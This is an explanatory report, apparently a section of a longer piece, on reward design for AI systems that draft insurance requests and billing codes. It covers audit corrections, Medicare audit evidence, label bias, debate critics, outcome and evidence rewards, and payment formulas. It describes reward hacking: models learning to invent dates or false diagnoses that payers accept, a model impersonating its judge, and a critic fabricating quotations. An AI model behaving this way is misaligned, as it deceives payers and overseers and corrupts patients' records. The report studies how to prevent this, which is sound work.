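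Measuring the effect of training on approvals requires access to the models. A developer could take two copies of the same coding model, train one on independent experts' codes and the other on payers' decisions about the same cases, and run both on old charts not used in training. Experts who didn't know which copy had produced which codes would then count the false and missing diagnoses. The developer wouldn't need to submit any claims. If the copy trained on payers' decisions added more false diagnoses, that would show such training can cause upcoding. To attribute the rise in hospitals' bills to this training, researchers would also need to know which of the tools now in use were trained this way, and so far the companies that sell them haven't said.

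## Rewards that add audits and independent labels

A hospital can keep training on payers' approvals and add audits, which check some approved requests against the patient's chart and the coverage rule. Audits cost far more than approvals, but each one establishes whether a request was correct and so rules out every answer key with a different label for it. The developer needs a way to keep the many approvals from outweighing the few audit labels. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, proposes a method called projected audit correction.

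### Pushing errors down without losing approvals

The method adds three steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The system writes a batch of requests, and the payer accepts or refuses each one. Ordinary training calculates g, the change in the model's parameters that would raise acceptance fastest.
2. Auditors check some of the accepted requests. From the ones that turn out to be wrong, the developer estimates h, the change that would make accepted errors more likely.
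3. The developer removes the part of h that would change total acceptance, which leaves v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g.
4. Training moves along g as usual and also moves against v. The full change is g − λv, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Step 3 matters because correct requests and accepted errors share many features. If both mention physical therapy, pushing directly against h could make the system mention therapy less and lose correct approvals too. Moving against v leaves total acceptance unchanged at that moment. Since every accepted request is either correct or wrong, any probability removed from accepted errors moves to correct approvals.

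Suppose a system has only two parameters, one for how often it mentions therapy and one for how often it makes up dates. Mentioning therapy raises acceptance, and making up dates turns correct requests into accepted errors without changing acceptance. If g is (2, 0) and h is (1, 1), then v is (0, 1), so the correction discourages making up dates without changing how often the system mentions therapy.

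The correction also has to be strong enough. Accepted errors become less common only if

λ‖v‖² > g·h,

which here means that λ must be greater than 2. With λ at 1, the system makes up fewer dates, but it mentions therapy so much more that accepted errors still increase.

### A limit on the error share

The paper also proves a bound on the accepted-error share q after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

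D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards errors, and κ measures how effective the correction is. If q starts at 30%, D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound falls to about 13% at t = 2 and then towards 10%. Doubling λκ would halve the 10% level. The bound reaches zero only if ordinary training stops pushing towards errors.

The proof needs three assumptions. The probabilities must change smoothly, with correct requests and accepted errors both remaining possible. The audits must cover every accepted error the system might produce. The correction must also stay strong enough throughout training, meaning that ‖v‖²/p never falls below κq, where p is the acceptance rate. The proof also keeps the earlier theory's assumption that the payer never changes its rules and never refuses a correct request.

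Auditing every accepted request is unrealistic, but the method can work without it if the errors that auditors find resemble the ones they miss. A hospital that audits only requests for knee scans might learn nothing about invented laboratory results. Picking requests at random would work better. If each accepted request has a known chance ρ of an audit, the developer counts every error found as 1/ρ errors. The estimate of h is then right on average, although a single batch can move training in the wrong direction when ρ is small.

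### The audited runs

The researchers tested the correction on the small language model that converts digits. Training it on acceptance alone had reduced its correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers repeated the training with audits, with and without step 3.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct, with step 3 | Correct, without step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
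| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. With step 3, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run, while auditing all of them took about 293.

The labels clearly produced most of the improvement, since the version without step 3 ended up at least as accurate. Step 3 made the improvement faster. With full auditing, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with step 3 and 65.6% without it. In four of the five runs without step 3, acceptance also dipped below its starting level before recovering, which for a hospital would mean more refused claims.

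The experiment's conditions favored the method. The audit labels were always right, the model had only one planted shortcut to unlearn, and the correction was always at least as large as the ordinary training step. The audit rate of one quarter was also very high for health insurance.

### When audits make cheating unprofitable

Audits can also work by deterrence. Suppose an upcoded claim brings in an extra amount G. With probability a, an auditor catches it, takes back G and adds a penalty of m times G. The hospital's average gain is

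G − a(1 + m)G,

so cheating loses money only if a(1 + m) is greater than 1.

| Chance of an audit | Penalty needed on top of repayment |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99 times the gain |
| 5% | More than 19 times the gain |
| 25% | More than 3 times the gain |
| 50% | More than the gain itself |

If the auditor only asks for the money back, m is zero and cheating never loses money. At a 5% audit rate, the hospital keeps, on average, 95% of what it gains. Auditors also miss errors. If they miss half of the errors in the records they check, a 5% audit rate works like a 2.5% rate, and the penalty has to exceed 39 times the gain.

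Few payers could impose a penalty of 19 times the gain, but a developer can do so inside the training process. Suppose the system earns one point per approval and loses 1 + m points when an audit finds an error. Its average reward is then

p − a(1 + m)pq.

This has the same effect as the audit correction without step 3, with λ equal to a(1 + m). If the developer audits 5% of approvals and deducts 20 points for each error it finds, the average reward is p(1 − q), the share of requests that are both approved and correct. The large deduction costs the hospital only the revenue from claims it shouldn't have sent.

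### Getting the penalty to the model

A government fine, by contrast, affects the model only if a developer builds it into the reward and traces it to the right claim. Suppose the government fines a hospital $1 million and the developer spreads this evenly over 10,000 claims. Every claim loses $100, whether or not it was false. Many training methods, including the one in the experiment on ICD codes, score each answer against the average of its group, so an equal deduction cancels out. The hospital therefore needs records that link each audit finding to the submission, the model version and, in a long list of diagnoses, the code that was wrong.

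Late audits also let errors stay in the training data. Medicare's hospital auditors could look back three years, so if a hospital retrains its system every month on all its past claims, a false claim could count as a success in 36 rounds of training before anyone corrects it. By then the system may have stopped making that error and started making others. The audit's label is still correct, and the developer can use it to test new versions on the same chart, but it is less useful for finding the current system's errors. Until a claim is audited, the developer should treat it as unchecked rather than correct.

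Rare penalties also make learning erratic. At a 5% audit rate, there's a 44% chance that auditors will check none of the 16 false claims in a batch, in which case training on that batch will reward all of them. For training, a hospital is better off having its own reviewers check a larger random sample before each update than waiting for the payer's auditors.

### Medicare's hospital audits

The best evidence on how hospitals respond to audits comes from Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor program. Four private firms, each with its own region, looked for mistakes in claims Medicare had already paid. From 2011 they could reclaim the payment for a hospital stay if the patient hadn't needed to be admitted. Some firms audited much more than others, so *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border.

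At the program's peak, the firms audited 4% of admissions. Each additional percentage point of admissions audited in 2011 led to about 2% fewer admissions by 2012. Medicare saved $24–29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. In the main estimate, 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and only a small part came from money that auditors took back.

Hospitals spent $178–218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a single jump in costs at the start, partly for software that compares a patient's record with the payer's rules. Counting both the hospitals' costs and Medicare's own, the savings were roughly $4–5 per dollar spent, which is still a good return.

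The audits don't seem to have harmed patients. From 2013, auditors could no longer question the need for a stay that spanned two midnights, counted from arrival at the emergency department. A patient who arrived at 1 a.m. was therefore more likely to face an audit than one who arrived at 11 p.m. Florida hospitals began to admit fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, including about 25% fewer of those with conditions of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. But return visits are a limited measure of health, and the Florida data didn't include deaths.

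The size of the response is surprising because Medicare added no penalty to the repayment. But auditors usually took back the whole payment for a short stay, which was more than the hospital had gained by admitting the patient. According to Shi's online appendix (2023), Medicare paid two to three times as much for a short admission as for keeping a similar patient under observation, though both probably cost the hospital about the same. If an admission pays $6,000 and observation pays $3,000, the hospital gains $3,000 by admitting and repays $6,000 if an auditor objects. In the formula, m is 1, so admitting loses money only if the audit rate is above 50%. The firms audited short stays much more often than other stays, but probably less than half the time.

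Something besides the expected repayment must therefore have changed hospitals' behavior. Shi suggests that many of the unnecessary admissions were honest mistakes that hospitals had little reason to fix. The response took about two years, whereas crackdowns on fraud tend to reduce spending almost immediately. Hospitals also disliked the paperwork and worried that audits might increase. Paperwork and possible future audits give a model trained on approvals no incentive to change, so the same audits might affect it much less.

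There is less evidence on coding. Hospitals that faced more audits reported fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. This suggests that upcoding fell, but hospitals may also have left out some true diagnoses to be safe. Only 5% of the audits led to a partial repayment, the usual result of correcting a code.

Audits of the private Medicare plans deal with coding directly. The health department's inspector general found that two plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated how sick their members were, leading to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). In November, CMS proposed changes to its own audits of these plans. It expects to collect an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment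 year (EconoTimes, 2026, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*). MedPAC's estimate of the cost of higher coding in 2026 is much larger, at $22 billion, as we would expect, because some of the extra diagnoses are accurate and an audit can't reclaim money for those. Neither figure measures deterrence, which accounted for most of the savings from the hospital audits.

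### Who can supply honest labels

The payer's auditors could supply labels, but they have a financial stake in the answer. The recovery firms earned 9–12.5% of the money they reclaimed. They lost the fee if the hospital won on appeal, which gave them a reason to avoid hopeless cases, but they still stood to earn more by calling a borderline claim an error.

Even a moderately biased auditor can produce unreliable labels when most approvals are correct. In the running example, the payer approved 560 warranted requests and 60 unwarranted ones. Suppose an auditor recognizes 90% of the real errors but also objects to 20% of the warranted requests. The auditor flags 54 errors and 112 warranted requests, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong. A system trained on these flags would learn to avoid many requests it ought to make.

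Appeals don't necessarily fix this problem. Hospitals contested so many of the firms' findings that 800,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by mid-2014. Medicare offered to pay 68% of each disputed claim if hospitals dropped their appeals, and they dropped almost 350,000. These settlements are useless as labels because hospitals received 68% whether their claims were right or wrong.

The hospital's own clinicians have the chart and can ask the doctor what happened. But the hospital loses money when they find an accepted error and gains money when they find a missing diagnosis. The same incentive led insurers to add codes and leave false ones in place. Internal labels are more trustworthy if the clinicians look for both kinds of mistake and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.

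An independent reviewer on a flat fee, who doesn't know what the payer decided, is the best of the three. The reviewer still needs the full chart, and sometimes a recording of the visit, to see what the letter leaves out. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. The expert and the coder at Oracle Health disagreed on more than half of their visits, so a developer should have two or more reviewers label some of the same cases and check how often they agree.

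### Why appealed cases mislead

Using appeals as labels can make wrongful denials look more common than they are, but developers may be tempted to do it because hospitals already have the data. In the running example, 37% of the payer's 380 denials were wrongful. Suppose doctors appeal 44 of them, about the usual proportion, and choose well enough that 40 were wrongful. A model trained on those 44 cases would learn that 91% of denials are wrongful.

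Appealed cases also contain no wrongly approved claims, since nobody appeals an approval. The recovery audits are skewed toward overpayments, because the firms used software to pick suspicious claims for manual review. Those reviews found overpayments 37% of the time in 2011, but that is not the error rate of Medicare claims in general.

Random sampling removes this bias because neither complaints nor auditors' suspicions affect which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the reviewer checks a random tenth of the 620 approvals and a random fifth of the 380 denials. On average, the 62 approvals will include 6 errors and the 76 denials will include 28 wrongful ones. Multiplying these counts by 10 and 5 gives the true totals of 60 and 140. The hospital can check expensive cases more often, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and no case has a chance of zero. Medicare already samples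 claims at random to estimate its rate of improper payments, in a separate program from the recovery audits.

Small samples are imprecise, and with 62 approvals, an audit could easily find 3 errors or 10 by chance alone. Sampling also can't correct a reviewer's mistakes. It misses requests that the system never sent, so the hospital should include some charts without a request.

A developer can put these labels straight into the reward. Let R be 1 if the payer approves and 0 if it refuses, and let c be 1 if the reviewer finds the request warranted and 0 if not. Requests that nobody reviews earn R. A reviewed request earns

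R + (c − R)/ρ,

where ρ is its chance of review. If ρ is 10%, a reviewed accepted error earns −9 and a reviewed wrongful denial earns 10. Averaged over the random choice of which requests to review, every warranted request earns 1 and every unwarranted one earns 0, whatever the payer decided. Approvals still help, because c and R agree wherever the payer was right, and the large corrections are then confined to its mistakes. Unlike the audit correction, which uses labels only for approved requests, this reward also encourages the system to keep sending warranted requests that the payer tends to refuse.

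### Adding a critic

If independent labels are too expensive, a developer might try to strengthen the judge instead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The model in training wrote a solution and then, in a second role as critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker language model that the researchers never updated, read both and voted eight times. If six votes favored the solution, the writer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

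Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic made a bigger difference after the peak. Without it, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability would be valuable to a hospital with too few labels to tell when to stop training.

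The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every case, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. Giving the writer a second turn to reply helped the weakened judge.

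A critic in insurance would gain from every refusal, much as the payer does. It could still be useful if it could read the chart and the judge could check the passages it quoted. If the critic and the judge saw only the letter, they could not discover that the woman with the painful knee had stopped exercising after two weeks. Unlike a mathematical solution, an insurance request usually doesn't contain everything needed to check it.

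### Restraining the learner

Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and penalizes the system for departing from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out when this is safe. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, on the reference policy's behavior. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on such a measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy.

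Their preferred penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate it, take each situation and action, square the change in how often it occurs, divide by how often it occurred under the reference policy, and add up the results. If A is the gain in measured reward and W is the gain in true reward, both in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

W ≥ (1/r)[A − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

In the running example, approval and warrant have a correlation of about 0.57. If training raises the approval rate from 62% to 72%, the formula guarantees that the warranted share hasn't fallen as long as χ² is below about 0.06. If one kind of accepted error grew from 1% of submissions to 10%, that alone would raise χ² by about 0.8, far above this limit.

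The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare all the actions the two policies take and the situations they reach, since one unusual action can lead to an entirely new situation. They tested their method on simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and on a language model trained on human preferences. It led to better true performance than the usual penalty in all four, and χ² divergence was less sensitive than Kullback–Leibler divergence to the size of the penalty.

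But a hospital needs independent labels to calculate the 0.57. If it guesses too high, it will set the penalty too low and the guarantee won't hold.

The penalty doesn't depend on which approved requests are correct, so it can also undo an improvement. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct letter half the time and a false one the other half, and the payer approves both. If audits have raised the system's share of correct letters to 80%, the penalty for departing from the reference policy pulls that share back towards 50%. If the reference policy is a model that imitates German hospitals' records from 2008, the penalty pulls the system towards false birth weights.

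Restraint is more useful alongside audits because a system that changes slowly will still be making many of the same errors when last month's labels arrive, so those labels can still help correct it.

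## Rewards based on outcomes, evidence and different payment rules

Audit labels and limits on drift correct a reward that is still based on the payer's approvals. A developer could instead leave approval out of the reward and score the patient's health or the evidence behind each statement. Payers and governments can also change how much money a distorted record brings in.

### Rewarding the patient's outcome

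The most direct alternative to rewarding approvals is to reward true outcomes. A hospital would give its system a point when the patient recovers, whatever the payer decided. The difficulties with this approach are easiest to see in research on treatment, where decisions affect the patient's health much more directly than in billing.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used hospital outcomes to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers took records from MIMIC-III, split each stay into four-hour steps, and sorted treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is zero until the stay ends, then +1 if the patient survived and −1 if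 the patient died.

This reward is both delayed and sparse. The training records contain 39,425 treatment decisions but only 4,043 outcomes, so there are about ten decisions for every result. A patient may survive nine good decisions and one bad one, and the reward doesn't identify the bad one. To spread the credit, the researchers trained a value model. Before the final step, it learns to score a treatment at

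0.99 × (estimated value of the patient's condition four hours later).

Repeating this calculation carries the result backwards from the end of the stay to the first decision. A separate language model, trained to imitate doctors, proposes eight treatments, and the value model picks among them. Pei and colleagues chose not to train the language model on outcomes directly, because they would have had to divide one result among all the decisions in a stay and the pieces of text expressing them.

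On 500 patients not used in training, the system had an estimated value of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the doctors. The system didn't treat any of these patients, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened, partly by giving more weight to patients whose doctors had made the choices the system would have made. These weights multiply at each step. If the system is twice as likely as the doctor to choose the recorded treatment at each of ten steps, the patient's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few patients therefore dominate the estimate, and the 500 patients carried about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. One version of the system had an estimated value of 1.02, although the highest possible true value is 1.

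The system also scored higher under a second method, 0.69 to 0.57, which uses a model of outcomes instead of weights. Because the first method uses the same outcome model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At a hospital in Beijing, the system's estimated advantage was only 0.06, with an error range that included zero.

Confounding adds to the uncertainty. Doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, so strong treatment tends to be associated with death even when it helps. The researchers adjusted for 20 recorded variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, but doctors also notice things that nobody records.

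An authorization letter affects the outcome much less directly than a dose of fluid does. The letter affects the payer's decision, which affects whether the woman with the painful knee gets her scan, and the scan may not change her treatment. Patients with persistent doctors may get more approvals and recover faster for reasons unrelated to the approvals. If a hospital rewards the system whenever a patient recovers, it also credits the letter with the effects of everything else that helped.

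### The temptation to pick easy patients

An outcome reward can also encourage a system to avoid the patients who most need help. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a mild problem and 100 with a severe one, and treatment helps only the severe cases.

| Invented example | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 90 | 90 |
| 100 severe cases | 60 | 30 |

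If the system requests treatment for everyone and the payer approves, 75% of its requests end in recovery. If it requests treatment only for the mild cases, that share rises to 90%, but the treatment helps nobody and 30 fewer patients recover.

Counting all 200 patients removes that incentive. The system then scores 150 for requesting treatment for everyone, 120 for requesting it only for the mild cases, and 150 for requesting it only for the severe ones. However, a hospital can still raise its score by admitting fewer severe cases. In the sepsis study, 15% of the Boston test patients died and 34% of the Beijing ones did, so a hospital paid per survivor would much prefer the Boston group.

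The usual remedy is to compare each patient's outcome with what doctors would expect for someone that sick. But the applicant system helps record how sick the patient is. If it exaggerates, the expected outcome gets worse, so the actual one looks better. An outcome reward that adjusts for recorded severity can therefore encourage upcoding even if no money depends on the codes.

A hospital could avoid this by randomly assigning each patient to one of two versions of the system and comparing the health of the two groups. Random assignment deals with confounding and doesn't rely on anyone's record of severity. But to reliably detect a rise in the recovery rate from 75% to 77%, the hospital would need more than 7,000 patients in each group. A large health system could do this to choose between two finished versions, but it would be far too slow for the thousands of small updates in reinforcement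 learning.

If the reward is based on survival to discharge, a patient who dies at home a week later counts as a success. Tracking survival for longer would be a better measure, but it would delay the reward further.

### Rewarding support in the record

A developer can check whether a patient's chart supports a letter long before anyone knows whether the patient recovered. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support agent with a reward based on this kind of check. The agent answers questions about a bank's referral program, which pays customers bonuses for inviting friends. It can look up the program's rules and the customer's records.

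The researchers split replies into separate factual claims and scored the agent's answers on precision and coverage. Precision measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports the claims in its answer. Coverage measures how fully the answer includes the claims a human operator made in reply to the same customer. About a quarter of the operators' claims lacked full support in the sources available to the agent, often because operators could see customer records that it couldn't. The researchers therefore tested coverage of all the operators' claims and of only the verified ones.

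| Reward | Answers flagged as unsupported or against the rules | Replies that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of all claims alone | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Coverage of verified claims alone | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Precision and verified coverage (F1) | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Rewarding precision alone encouraged evasive answers, because the agent could avoid unsupported claims by writing a short reply, ignoring part of the question or passing the customer to a person. The evasion shows up mainly in how many replies met the customer's need, since the agent still answered in text 77.6% of the time, slightly more than before training. Rewarding coverage alone led the agent to add more false claims, even when only verified claims counted toward its score, because false claims carried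 no penalty.

The F1 score, which balances the two, gives nothing to an answer that is fully supported but contains none of the operator's claims. The final reward is built around

p(0.3 + 0.7c),

where p is precision and c is coverage. An answer with perfect precision earns 0.3 with no coverage and 1 with full coverage. If only half of its claims have support, it can earn at most 0.5.

The final result depended on more than evidence scores. When trained with F1, the agent nearly stopped looking things up, so the researchers added a small bonus for finding the relevant rules. Doubling that bonus made unsupported answers more common again. The researchers also added penalties for specific errors that human reviewers had complained about, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. Replacing a general penalty for breaking rules with these specific ones,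 while keeping the same core formula, lowered the share of flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%.

The percentages depend heavily on which language model judged the answers. Other models flagged between 1.5% and 9.5% of the final agent's answers, though all of them rated it above an agent trained by imitation. Human reviewers agreed after examining 800 live conversations for each agent. They found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained agent's. This is good evidence that rewarding supported answers can work outside a laboratory, at least in one narrow service.

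### From customer support to appeals

Much of this method would also work for appeal letters. Software could split a letter into claims, such as "she completed eight weeks of supervised exercise", and look for each one in the patient's chart. It could also check whether cited papers exist, which would have caught most of the references that language models invented in the radiology appeals.

Coverage is harder to carry over because someone has to decide which facts a good letter should contain. If the developer compiles that list from successful appeals, it will omit facts that hurt a request, such as an improvement in the patient's knee. An independent reviewer should therefore write the list from the chart and include the unfavorable facts.

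Precision also gives trivial and decisive claims equal weight. If a letter contains ten claims and the only false one is that the patient completed the exercises, its precision is 90%. Adding ten true but irrelevant details raises that to 95%. A false claim about a coverage requirement should remove most or all of the system's reward, however many true claims the letter contains. A completely accurate letter can also be written for a request the rules don't cover, so the reward also has to depend on whether the policy covers the request.

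The bigger problem is that somebody may have written the record to support a bill. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that a source can support a claim and still be wrong. If a German hospital recorded a baby's weight as 1,490 grams when it was really 1,510, its files would fully support a claim for the lower weight. Likewise, if an AI scribe exaggerates a symptom in a note and a coding tool cites that note, the tool's precision is still perfect.

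Medicare has faced this problem with diagnoses that insurers find by searching old charts. For 2027 payments, CMS will exclude chart-review diagnoses that aren't linked to a recorded service, except for members who switch insurers. Norwood's *CMS 2027 Medicare Advantage final rate announcement* quotes the agency's reason, that payment should reflect health status "as evidenced by clinical encounters". The rule makes it harder to add a diagnosis that no doctor was dealing with. An insurer could still arrange a visit mainly to collect diagnoses, because the visit would also produce a service record.

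By the same principle, a developer could give more weight to evidence created before the request and for a purpose other than payment. A laboratory measurement or a pharmacy's refill record is harder to manipulate than a summary written for the insurer. But even genuine records can document pointless care, like the token therapy sessions in the invented contest over back injections. The records would show that the sessions took place, and a clinician would still have to judge whether they were a serious attempt at treatment.

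### Using approval only to check the form

Whatever reward the developer chooses, the hospital needs the payer to accept its claims. It could train the system on evidence and independent labels, and use refusals only to fix the form of a submission. If the payer's portal rejects a claim for a missing subscriber number, software adds it. The software can also attach a record or copy a date from the chart, but it can't change a diagnosis or the patient's history.

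This keeps the payer's mistakes out of the training. The model gets no reward when the payer accepts an error and no penalty when the payer wrongly denies a request, so neither mistake changes the model's weights. Training also doesn't discourage the model from submitting warranted requests that the payer usually refuses.

The distinction between form and substance needs some checking, because a stock phrase such as "failed conservative management" can hide a relevant fact. A payer can also obscure the distinction by demanding one more document when its real objection is the cost. The hospital would then treat a dispute about coverage as a paperwork problem.

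A greater risk is that approval returns through selection. Suppose 10% of the system's drafts for unwarranted requests contain an exaggeration that the payer would accept. If the hospital writes one draft per request and sends it, 10% of these requests succeed. If it writes eight drafts and sends the one that a predictor rates most likely to win approval, the chance that at least one of them contains a winning exaggeration is

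1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

With an accurate predictor, accepted errors become almost six times as common, although nobody has trained the model on an approval.

There is a limit to how far such selection can change a system's behavior. According to a formula that Pei and colleagues use, picking the best of N samples changes the original probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

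For eight drafts this is about 1.2, so one kind of draft could still become up to 78 percentage points more common. For two drafts the limit is 31 points, and in the example the actual rise would be 9 points, from 10% to 19%. A hospital can therefore reduce the pressure by allowing few retries, though even one retry adds some pressure.

The sepsis study shows how strong an effect selection can have. The language model was trained only to imitate doctors, with no reward for patient survival, but letting the value model choose among the language model's proposals produced most of the estimated gain over imitation. An approval predictor in the same position would select just as consistently for whatever payers accept.

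Choosing between versions of a system by their approvals has a similar effect. Suppose five versions each get 560 warranted approvals per 1,000 requests, plus 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 accepted errors respectively. A manager who keeps the version with the most approvals will keep the one with 80 errors. If developers build the next five versions from that one, the errors can accumulate. Saving approved drafts as examples for the next round of fine-tuning also brings approval back into training.

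Stoianov and colleagues had to guard against this when they chose which agent to release. They compared the share of conversations that each agent closed without a human operator. This share resembles an approval rate, because a customer can give up without getting help. They also had experts review conversations, and required that fewer than 5% contain serious errors. The agent they chose closed more conversations than the other agents they could run in-house, and it made the fewest serious errors.

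A hospital could go further and choose between versions using only independent labels, as long as refusals for missing or malformed paperwork stayed below a set limit. Once a version met that limit, more approvals wouldn't count in its favor.

### Paying less for codes that are easy to manipulate

A payer can also weaken the incentive to distort a record by changing its payment rules so that the distortion earns less. Michael Geruso, one of the economists who measured the inflated risk scores in private Medicare plans, recommended that payment formulas rely less on the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, according to UT Austin News' *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*.

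Suppose Medicare pays an insurer an extra $3,000 a year for a diagnosis, and finding a reason to record it costs the insurer $200. The insurer gains $2,800 from each false diagnosis. If Medicare cuts the extra payment to $1,000, the gain falls to $800, and if Medicare pays nothing extra, the gain disappears. But people who really have the illness may still cost an extra $3,000 a year. The insurer would then lose money on them and have a reason to avoid them, which is the problem risk adjustment is meant to solve. Cutting the payment makes most sense for vague or mild conditions that are easy to record and cheap to treat.

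Medicare made this kind of change between 2024 and 2026, when it phased in a new formula, V28. About 2,000 diagnosis codes no longer raise payments, according to ASP-RCM Solutions, a billing company. The formula also constrains some of the weights, which limits how much an insurer can gain by choosing one related diagnosis over another.

Estimates of coding intensity fell as the formula took effect. MedPAC had projected that coding would raise private plans' risk scores by 16.4% in 2025, before the cut that the law requires. It lowered this projection to 12.5% once it had data from the first year of V28, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* reports that the excess remaining after the cut fell from 10% in 2023 to about 4% in 2026. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports the reform, writes that MedPAC and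 CMS expect the full formula to reduce coding intensity by around 8%.

In June, MedPAC (2026) also presented a comparison of individual organizations. V28 reduced coding intensity most at those where it had been highest under the old formula, as we would expect if the new formula removed the diagnoses that aggressive coders relied on.

This is reasonable evidence that the change saved money, but weaker evidence that it made records more honest. Researchers measure coding intensity by risk scores, so deleting a code from the formula lowers measured intensity even if insurers keep recording the diagnosis as before. Some of the deleted diagnoses were surely accurate. Medicare also switched every insurer on the same schedule, which left no comparison group.

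Insurers can adapt too, and MedPAC warns that coding intensity under V28 may change as they do. ASP-RCM Solutions already offers to find patients whose scores dropped under V28 and build a "recapture worklist" of conditions to put back on the claim. The company specifies conditions that doctors can document, so the list may be entirely accurate, but it wouldn't be used to find diagnoses to remove.

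In January, CMS (2026) predicted that the coding trend would raise private plans' scores by another 2.45% in 2027. At that rate, and with no other changes, the trend would cancel out an 8% reduction in a little over three years. The agency had also proposed updating the formula with newer data but decided against it, so the 2027 weights are still based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). Keeping the same weights gives insurers more time to learn which codes increase their payments.

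A system trained on revenue could adapt to a new payment formula faster than staff could. A developer can put the formula's new weights into the reward and retrain, and the model will shift toward the easily recorded diagnoses that still pay. A new formula therefore has to reduce the gain from the next most profitable distortion as well as the current one.

### Setting prices from the insurers' own records

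CMS is developing a formula based on private plans' own data instead of traditional Medicare's, according to Johnson's *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment* (2026). This could fix the overpayment that occurs when insurers record accurate diagnoses more completely than traditional Medicare does.

In the earlier invented example, an insurer that accurately recorded 30 cases of an illness received $90,000 for patients who cost an extra $42,000. If Medicare set the price from the insurer's complete records, it would pay the average extra cost of $1,400 per case, or $42,000 in total.

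Each insurer would still gain by adding false diagnoses. Suppose one of ten such insurers reports the illness in 10 healthy people. The average extra cost falls to about $1,355 per recorded case. The dishonest insurer collects this for 40 people and gains about $12,200, while the other nine lose about $1,355 each. Medicare's total spending stays the same, so honest insurers pay for the false codes instead of taxpayers.

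The change could also remove a safeguard. Johnson notes that the law requires Medicare to correct for differences in coding only until the formula uses private plans' own data.

### Medi-Sim and distortion that moves

A payer that blocks one kind of distortion may cause another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. In each of 200 periods, patients arrive with different levels of urgency and complexity. Coders assign each patient a billing group, which may overstate the patient's complexity. Care teams then accept, refuse or delay patients and decide how much effort to spend on those they treat. At the end of the period, the hospital receives payments, auditors penalize some false codes, and teams share a bonus based on a performance score.

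Formulas determine how the teams respond. Each team's payoff is

α(revenue − cost) + β(patients' health) + bonus − fatigue,

where α and β are the weights on profit and health. The researchers tried 121 combinations of these weights and ran each one 30 times. Three of them show the main pattern.

| Weight on profit, health | Upcoding | Complex patients refused | Simple patients refused | Final funds |
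|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 5,452 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 8.0% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 3,487 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15 |

A strong weight on health nearly eliminated upcoding and stopped the teams from favoring easy patients. But rewarding outcomes without counting costs has another danger. The teams kept putting in effort that barely improved anyone's health, which left the hospital with almost no money.

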